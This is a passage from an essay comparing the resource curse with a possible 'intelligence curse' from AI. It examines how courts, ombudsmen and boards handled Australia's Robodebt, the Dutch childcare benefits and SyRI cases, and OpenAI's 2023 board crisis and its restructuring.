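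The interaction is statistically significant (p = 0.019) but rather fragile. When Mehlum and colleagues left out African countries, the coefficient fell from 15.4 to 11.0 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Every country that reached the 0.93 threshold was a rich industrial one, so the estimate is weak evidence of what good courts would do for a poor country with oil. The threshold also depends on the kind of resource. When they looked only at minerals, which are easier to seize than farmland, the interaction was stronger and the implied threshold fell to about 0.60. Botswana, a diamond producer whose rapid growth they attribute to good institutions, scored 0.70, which is above only the lower threshold.

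The regression also can't establish whether the resources or the institutions came first. The ratings behind the index date from the 1980s, when Nigeria had been producing oil for over twenty years, so a low score doesn't show what its institutions were like in 1956. The resource data are too early for Norway. They date from 1970, a year before it began producing oil, so its resource score reflects exports such as fish and timber. Mehlum and colleagues note that resource abundance and institutional quality are only weakly correlated, which suggests that resources don't usually ruin institutions. If they sometimes do, badly governed countries suffer what *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) calls a double resource curse.

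### Whether oil is to blame

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with each other can't separate the effect of oil from the other differences between countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, they found only eight where democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse when they used statistical models.

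Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Most countries became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil state that improved slightly may still have improved much less than it would have without oil. Comparing it only with its own past hides this. The data also cover a long period, for most of which governments had no oil money to misuse. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year until 1918. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Then governments renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry. One study that Andersen and Ross cite found that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

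Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil had the same chance of becoming democratic, about 1.7% a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the chance was 1.6% for those with oil and 3.7% for those without. At the later rates, an autocracy would have a 27% chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years if it had oil and a 53% chance if it didn't.

The size of oil's effect is less clear. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if oil's effect is assumed to change in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is assumed to change in 1984. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause, because the data on it are poor. But a rival explanation would need to involve a difference between oil states and other countries that began to matter only around 1980,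 and it is hard to think of one.

Menaldo's later book, *The Institutions Curse* (2016), reverses the usual argument by holding that weak states become dependent on resources because they can't raise money in other ways. Collecting income tax takes thousands of honest officials, whereas an oil company can pay for its concession with one bank transfer. The usual measure of dependence, oil's share of the economy, can also mislead. If two countries each sell $10 billion of oil, but one has $90 billion of other output and the other has $10 billion, oil makes up 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second. The second country may be dependent on oil only because the rest of its economy is failing, even though it looks cursed by oil. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes supporting evidence from Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that resource *abundance*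 goes with faster growth and better institutions, and argued that conflict and bad institutions lead to *dependence*. This argument fits the order of events in Nigeria fairly well.

Scholars have not settled the dispute. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a book on the political research, reports large differences between regions and substantial evidence against any political curse. But even researchers who believe in the curse don't think it affects every kind of government. Andersen and Ross say that in other studies oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This study is better evidence for the value of early institutions than the 1980s ratings, because it looks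 at how democratic countries were before they found oil.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the rentier argument to AI. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, income tax revenue shrinks, the government relies on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and a new school no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the *intelligence curse*. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse because AI will keep improving and can't run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries before its oil loses value, but a government that relies on AI revenue would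 have no such deadline.

Drago and Laine also suggest how to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They would worry if state budgets came to look more like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30%, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mining provides about a third, or Saudi Arabia, where oil provides 75%. But this is a poor warning sign on its own, because Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, yet Norwegians have far more control over their government.

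The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen doubts the standard account of the resource curse and thinks Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to be useful examples. He also finds the predicted future implausible. He argues that if AI could do every job, it could do the jobs at companies able to make chemical or biological weapons, so it would already be extremely dangerous. Lermen expects people to lose control of such systems, so he considers unemployment a secondary concern. Drago and Laine reply that they also expect AI to keep improving, and that the distribution of economic power will matter a great deal if people stay in control.

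Other critics agree that these incentives exist but think they work too slowly to be the main danger, because AI-assisted coups, lobbying or propaganda could take power from voters long before the tax base changed. Drago and Laine answer that coups and lobbying become easier once most people have lost their economic role. They accept that propaganda is a different problem, which their essays address only in passing.

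Their argument may also underrate voting. Retired people usually pay less tax than workers, so a government interested only in revenue would let their pensions shrink. Democracies generally maintain pensions, because pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. If most voters lost their jobs to AI, they would have a strong interest in taxing the companies that owned it. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. They want to strengthen democratic institutions, spread AI among ordinary people and protect the world against AI catastrophes without centralising control. It is still disputed whether elections would constrain people in power who no longer needed voters for anything else.

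### How far AI resembles oil

A ruler with oil money still needs people to serve in the army and run the ports and ministries. Nigeria's presidents could ignore taxpayers more easily than their own officers, several of whom overthrew them. Depending on officers did little for ordinary Nigerians, but it meant no ruler could act entirely alone. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this limit, so on this point the comparison with oil understates the danger of AI.

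Oil states also sell to countries where people work for wages. Nigeria's government can neglect Nigerian workers because foreign motorists and factories pay for the country's oil, and that demand depends on other countries not neglecting their own workers. Not every country can do this at once. If AI replaced workers everywhere, companies that sell to households would lose their customers, and at least some owners would want people to have money. Drago and Laine respond that companies and governments could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves and leave most people out. That may be possible, but no oil state is an example of it.

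AI income may also be less secure than oil income. An oil field usually keeps most of its value when others find oil, but an AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. A developer has to keep spending on chips and research, and competition may pass much of the gain to customers. The comparison with oil works best if one or two companies get far ahead of the rest.

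The most important difference is probably who gets the money. AI income reaches companies first, as most oil income outside the West did before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil held back democracy in that period. A government that doesn't receive the income can't use it to become less dependent on taxpayers. It might even become poorer at first. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers who replace staff with AI owe less payroll tax. A government short of money would need its remaining taxpayers more, though it would also have less to spend on judges and inspectors. The rents would go to companies, which don't have to win elections.

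Many countries would have neither the AI companies nor much of the income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI comes from a foreign multinational. The multinational charges a tax-deductible licence fee and books its profits abroad, so corporate tax collects almost nothing. If the country does nothing else, the AI owner uses its profits to buy domestic companies and ends up with about 70% of the capital stock. A digital levy reduces that share to roughly 50%, and a withholding tax with the proceeds paid directly to citizens reduces it to about 40%.

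Such countries would also find it hard to copy the nationalisations of the 1970s. Oil companies needed contracts with governments to get the oil, but *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) observes that AI companies present themselves as the ones offering the resource. A government could seize a foreign company's data centre but would still depend on the company for the next model.

A government that lived on AI taxes would be more like an oil state, because it would depend on a few companies and hardly at all on its citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after people. The paper overstates the oil evidence by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile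 with Oman's record on child mortality. But its point about timing is good, and it applies equally to who controls the revenue, because voters have more power to decide that while their work still matters than they might have later. Paying the revenue directly to citizens, as in the simulation, would leave the government less money that it could spend without relying on them.

### What Norway can and cannot show

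Norway shows that resource income doesn't always free a government from answering to its citizens. Its parliament already controlled taxes and spending, and it used the same powers to control the oil money. Parliament could see the oil income and had set up a regulator before most of the money arrived.

Norway's success can't be confidently attributed to these institutions, because nobody knows how well its parliament would have managed without the country's other advantages. In the data that Mehlum and colleagues used, Norway's income per economically active person in 1965 was about nine times Nigeria's. Its oil lies under the North Sea, out of reach of rebels, while much of Nigeria's lies in the densely populated Niger Delta. Colonial borders put several large peoples with competing claims into one Nigerian state. Norway was also lucky to find oil just before governments gained more bargaining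 power than the oil companies.

Norway's institutions have also never had to constrain a government that didn't need Norwegians' work. About 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from people's work, and people staff the ministries, the oil platforms and the army. In the model of producers and grabbers, a larger windfall requires stronger institutions. The threshold for institutional strength is 0.25 if the resource rent is a third of what firms would otherwise earn, and 0.9 if it is nine times as much. If AI came to provide most of a country's income, institutions that had coped well with oil could be too weak even if they hadn't deteriorated.

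## Automated benefit enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands

Norway's parliament controlled the oil money with powers it already had. Australia and the Netherlands have similar institutions, including independent judges, auditors, ombudsmen and competitive elections. Yet in the 2010s both governments used automated systems to demand large sums that people didn't owe, and continued for years after their own lawyers had warned them.

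Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging, which divides a year's earnings by the number of fortnights and is not AI in any modern sense. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by risk. Both cases matter for AI because a government that uses a stronger system to police benefits will answer to the same courts and ombudsmen.

### How averaging creates a false debt

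Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, relied on people to report those earnings, while the tax office had only annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department checked one against the other. The department spread each person's annual figure evenly over the year, asked them to explain any difference from the earnings they had reported for each fortnight, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

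Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year and correctly reports no earnings for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight. To simplify the real rules slightly, suppose the benefit is A$550 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, she would be entitled to only

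550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100.

The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty fee, which would bring the bill to A$6,435. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

Officials had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. The scheme made it routine and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. The department had good reason to expect errors. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal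 Commission report* (2023).

*Accountability and justice*, the final report of a Senate inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before anyone received a letter, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, gave the first warning that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with that law. In January 2015 the department told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a version stating that officials would not change how they assessed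 income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting.

The lawyers were right, but another department ran the scheme and the lawyers could not take their advice to Cabinet themselves. Staff who handled the cases had even less influence. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, without effect. Officials' objections changed very little in this case, although people sometimes argue that human officials protect the public because they can refuse orders.

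The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual benefit decisions, began setting aside debts calculated by averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* counts this as the first of five such rulings by Carney. Human Services accepted the tribunal's decisions for the people who had appealed but kept using the method on everyone else.

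It also chose not to challenge the rulings, which kept them private. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Somebody with an identical debt therefore couldn't easily learn that the tribunal would probably cancel it. Carney didn't make the legal argument public until April 2018, in an academic article.

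The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a better chance of stopping the scheme, because an ombudsman can investigate a whole programme. The office opened an investigation in early 2017 after a surge of complaints. Social Services officials met its staff that January without mentioning the 2014 advice. They then obtained a second opinion from one of the lawyers behind that advice, who now argued that averaging was lawful as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of the scheme, the officials first sent only the new opinion. They later supplied both, falsely claiming that Human Services had changed its plan in response to the earlier concerns.

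In an April 2017 report on Robodebt, the Ombudsman gave substantial weight to a letter in which the head of Social Services vouched for the scheme's legality. Both departments then quoted the report to defend the scheme, so the investigation probably helped to prolong it.

The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains that the Ombudsman could have issued formal notices, with possible penalties for anyone who didn't comply. The office only made requests, apparently because it trusted public servants to answer honestly. It also had no legal right to search the departments' computer systems for documents they had left out.

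Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the Ombudsman's office deserved strong criticism but asks whether it was entitled to make the mistake of not publicly questioning the scheme's legality. This defence is somewhat convincing for 2017, when officials were hiding the evidence, but less so for 2019, when the Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report. The new head of Human Services objected that the section might influence a pending court case and insisted that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section in March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department that the person suing it had a good chance of winning, but the department head did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

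A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the system until it was fair, but the government rejected the recommendation. Senators could question officials and publish what they learned, but they couldn't order a department to stop.

Officials also avoided receiving critical advice in final form. In 2017 the head of Human Services decided that the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers should not deliver a critical report they had almost finished. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that threatened the whole scheme. The department paid the firm but never asked it to finalise the opinion, and Robodebt continued for another 15 months.

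### The court cases of 2019

In February 2019 a benefit recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt within days, which the Royal Commission later judged to be part of a strategy to avoid a ruling on averaging. In June a second recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a similar case.

The department could ignore a tribunal ruling or leave a consultant's report unfinished, but it had to answer a lawsuit. It eventually asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, whether it had a defence. On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process didn't comply with social security law. The responsible minister learned of the advice five weeks later. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. On 27 November the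 court declared, with both sides' agreement, that averaged tax data could not establish Amato's debt.

The threat of a judgment therefore stopped Robodebt shortly before the court made any order. This was nine and a half months after the first lawsuit and almost five years after the first legal advice. The lawyers who advised in 2014 and the Solicitor-General were both interpreting the Social Security Act 1991, and Robodebt was illegal without any new law on automated decisions.

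### Repayment and blame

The Australian government agreed to settle a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government promised to refund more than A$720 million, drop a further A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people. The compensation averaged only A$280 per person, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* notes that the A$112 million also had to cover legal costs.

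The claimants didn't yet know how much officials had known. The Senate inquiry called for a Royal Commission, which is a temporary public inquiry with power to compel evidence. A new government set one up in August 2022. In July 2023 it reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had deceived Cabinet and the Ombudsman. It also linked the scheme to several suicides. The claimants used the new evidence to appeal against their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

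The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which implies an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments, and mid-2028 as the start of payments for people who want an individual assessment, some of whom will have waited more than a decade. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of all the debts it raised.

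Individual officials have faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but referred neither for prosecution. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence. The inquiry could establish what had happened partly because witnesses' answers couldn't be used to convict them.

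### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare and claim much of the cost from the tax authority, which pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a model to help choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model was self-learning, so it could adjust from experience without a programmer specifying each change. It took into account whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that people without it received higher risk scores.

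Self-learning can make this kind of bias worse. Suppose there are equal numbers of Dutch and foreign parents, and 10% of each group's claims contain a mistake. If officials check 500 foreign claims and 100 Dutch ones, they will find about 50 mistakes in the foreign claims and 10 in the Dutch ones. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct will learn that foreign parents make five times as many mistakes, and will recommend checking even more of their claims.

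The debts were so large because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing, not because of the model. For example, a family's childcare might cost €10,000, of which the state paid €8,000 and the parents were supposed to pay €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500, they had to return the whole €8,000, though they were only €500 short. The authority also had a team that investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to all their clients, so a parent could be ruined even if the model wasn't involved.

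OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that the authority made tens of thousands of parents repay supposed debts, some in six figures, and that the overwhelming majority of victims had immigrant backgrounds. An article reprinted in the AI Incident Database describes a student with three young children who received a bill for over €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences.

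Parents appealed, but the highest court for benefit disputes, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for most of the decade. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position and ruled that the authority could reduce a benefit in proportion to the shortfall and had to consider the effects of demanding repayment. In 2021 the court published a review of its own case law and admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

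The failure of the Dutch judges is perhaps the most uncomfortable in either country. They were independent, had authority over the tax office, could cancel its decisions and had seen case after case of families losing everything over small sums, but they thought the law required this. The five questions may not reveal this kind of failure, because an institution can have the information and power to prevent a wrong and still not recognise it as one.

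In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the Dutch tax authority wrote that it had wronged the clients of one childminding agency and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families and recommended compensation. Unlike the Australian ombudsman, the Dutch one identified the injustice, but it could only make recommendations, and the government didn't start paying those families until late 2019.

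Persistent questions from two members of parliament and reporting by the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws eventually led to a parliamentary inquiry. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament, which had passed the strict law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due in March. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he stayed in office.

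The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Such fines can hurt a company, but the tax authority was paying them into the same treasury that funds it. They probably mattered mainly as an official finding that the state had discriminated.

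Compensation has been slow. The Dutch government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents, but many were still waiting for a decision on losses above that amount, such as a lost house or career.

### SyRI

The Dutch government lost a separate case over SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) much sooner. SyRI combined tax, housing, work, benefits and other records from different public bodies to flag people for fraud investigation. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces the practice back to earlier projects, including one in 2005 that compared benefit recipients' water use with their declared living arrangements in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised that project. Officials moved the work into a closed environment that they called the "black box",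 and in 2014 an amended law gave SyRI an explicit legal basis. The early criticism thus led to a better legal basis for linking records but did not end the practice.

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union confederation later joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between privacy and the fight against fraud, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

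The SyRI claimants had two advantages over the childcare parents. First, SyRI was set out in a published law, so they could challenge the law itself without finding someone the system had wrongly flagged. Finding such a person would have been difficult because the authorities didn't notify people of their risk reports. Second, the judges didn't need to understand how the risk model worked, because its secrecy was part of what made the law unlawful. This is encouraging for cases about AI systems too complicated for a court to examine.

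The judgment used a 1950 convention to stop a new system, but only after SyRI had run in five projects since 2015. The ruling did not settle the wider issue. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

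### Knowledge in one place, power in another

The table applies the five questions to each body. The last column gives the time from the body's warning, or from the first lawsuit, until the government stopped the practice. For the childcare scandal, the period ends when the court changed its position in October 2019.

| Body | Did it know? | Authority over the actor? | Independent? | Could it stop or punish? | Time until the stop |
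|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian department's lawyers | Yes, in 2014 | No | Weakly | No | Almost 5 years |
| Australian appeals tribunal | Yes | Yes | Yes | One debt at a time | 32 months |
| Australian Ombudsman | Officials misled it | Yes | Yes | Could only recommend | 31 months |
| Australian Senate committee | Partly | Limited | Partly | Could only recommend | 29 months |
| Australian Federal Court | Yes, once people sued | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9½ months |
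| Australian Royal Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could refer people to other bodies | Reported over 3½ years afterwards |
| Dutch tax authority's legal adviser | Yes, in 2017 | No | No | No | 31 months |
| Dutch National Ombudsman | Yes, in 2017 | Yes | Yes | Could only recommend | 26 months |
| Dutch Council of State | Saw the debts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but upheld them | Most of a decade |
| Dutch parliamentary inquiry | Yes, in 2020 | Yes | Partly | Could bring down ministers | Reported 14 months afterwards |
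| Dutch data protection authority | Yes, by 2020 | Yes | Yes | Could fine | First fine 2 years afterwards |
| The Hague District Court (SyRI) | Yes, once groups sued | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22 months |

The bodies that learned of the problem first had the least power to stop it. In both countries, a government lawyer saw it years before the practice ended but could only put it in writing. Courts could stop the practice, but only after somebody sued, and poor people with debts of a few thousand dollars rarely sue a government. The long delays were mostly the time it took for information about the problem to reach the courts.

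Officials could also prolong that process by leaving an opinion in draft, declining to appeal, or answering only part of a request. Each step was easier than admitting an error that would cost the budget hundreds of millions, and the people harmed by the delay had no part in these decisions.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings that raise important points of law, that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have more power to obtain information. It also called for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

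### Whether the institutions worked in the end

Both histories also support a more favourable reading. Journalists, legislators, lawyers and judges used their existing powers to end Robodebt and the all-or-nothing rule, and both governments apologised and paid the people affected. Robodebt cost Australia more than the debts it had tried to collect, which should deter future finance ministers who hope for easy savings. A dictatorship with the same software would probably have suppressed the complaints and kept the money.

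I would not dismiss this reading, but it depends on luck as well as institutions. 

The Royal Commission followed a change of government, and the second Australian settlement would probably not exist without its evidence. Taxpayers funded the compensation, while most of the people who made the decisions kept their careers. Refunds also cannot undo the broken marriages and suicides.

The technology was also unusually easy to understand. Any lawyer could see what was wrong with dividing a casual worker's annual income by 26, yet stopping the practice took five years. A department that relied on a complicated AI model could more plausibly claim that nobody had known about the model's errors.

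Later events in Australia support both readings. The government has strengthened the Ombudsman's position, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still asking for a law on automated decisions (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). In October 2026 the Ombudsman published a 104-page report on an algorithm that sets the level of home care for older people. UA.News, summarising a story in The Guardian, reports that the Ombudsman called the tool unfair and criticised a rule that stopped assessors from overriding its results, even when they thought the results were clinically wrong. This time the office challenged the system openly and asked for the law to be changed so that assessors could correct the results themselves.

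## OpenAI's nonprofit board and other checks inside AI companies

The government lawyers who first saw that Robodebt was probably illegal had no power to stop it. OpenAI's founders gave insiders far more power by putting the company that makes ChatGPT under a board that could dismiss its chief executive and, in principle, put the public's interests ahead of profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, but within days it had to agree to his return.

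### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors' returns were limited, to 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For example, if a first-round investor put in $10 million and the stake earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $4 billion.

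OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with investors' interests.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were from outside the company. According to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from that month, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself. Microsoft had no seat, although The Fletcher School puts its investment at more than $13 billion by 2024.

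### The removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no details. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to reverse its decision. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

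No court had ruled against the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new directors concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The old directors had the legal power to keep him out, but they depended on three groups that could impose severe consequences for that decision.

The investors probably had the least leverage. Some of them considered suing, but OpenAI had advised them in its own paperwork to think of their investment as something like a donation. Microsoft had more leverage because it supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on and already had a licence to much of its technology. The staff could do the most damage, because if everyone who signed the letter had left, the board would have controlled a company with perhaps 70 employees. The rest would have gone on building the same systems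 at Microsoft, where no charitable mission bound them, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Shefter argues that a civil service's professional rules survive the rise of new political parties only if some powerful group wants to keep them. Almost nobody inside OpenAI had a comparable interest in keeping the board independent.

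It is hard to tell how much of this failure came from the structure and how much from the way the directors handled the decision. They surprised Microsoft and the staff with it and never gave a convincing public explanation. A board that had its evidence and a successor ready might have kept more of the staff's support, though it would still have needed most of them to accept the decision.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

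Investors pressed for a more conventional company. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it removed the profit caps. That December it proposed to run its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health and education, with no control over the company. It would hold a stake that press reports put at about $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation.

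The opponents included former employees, charities and trade unionists. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition of critics, argued that the founders had given the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. On this view, even a generous grant to hospitals couldn't make up for losing control of AGI. Former employees also filed a brief in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes the brief as urging the court to take the limits of the nonprofit form seriously. In May 2025, ten days after dropping its plan to end nonprofit control, OpenAI answered a petition from another group with a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, which accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

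American law makes state attorneys general responsible for protecting a charity's purpose, because a charity has no owners to do so. Critics of an ordinary company, by contrast, can usually only complain when it changes its structure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, under a statute from the 1950s, and neither office needed a new law on AI to oversee OpenAI.

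Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after news reports of the plan, and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. Her office says that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change the plan. They then negotiated for several more months. Unlike the Australian officials who hid their legal advice, OpenAI couldn't reorganise itself in secret. The attorneys general also had leverage because OpenAI's investors needed the deal to go through, and OpenAI depended on their money, which had earlier weakened its board.

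### The conditions of October 2025

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

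The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

The most important conditions concern safety. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee could only make recommendations when OpenAI (2024) first set it up, and Altman was a member. Its chair must now not sit on the company's board.

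According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit also lost the profit caps, its right to govern AGI, and the priority of its mission in decisions that don't concern safety, such as lobbying. The statement still calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) was more critical, describing the nonprofit as only "nominally" in control.

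Shareholders also gained the power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removing a director without the Foundation's support would be difficult with the shareholdings at closing. The other shareholders held 74%, so they would need about nine-tenths of their shares voted for removal, and they couldn't reach two-thirds without Microsoft. This will get easier if the Foundation sells shares or new investors dilute its stake.

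### Who can enforce them

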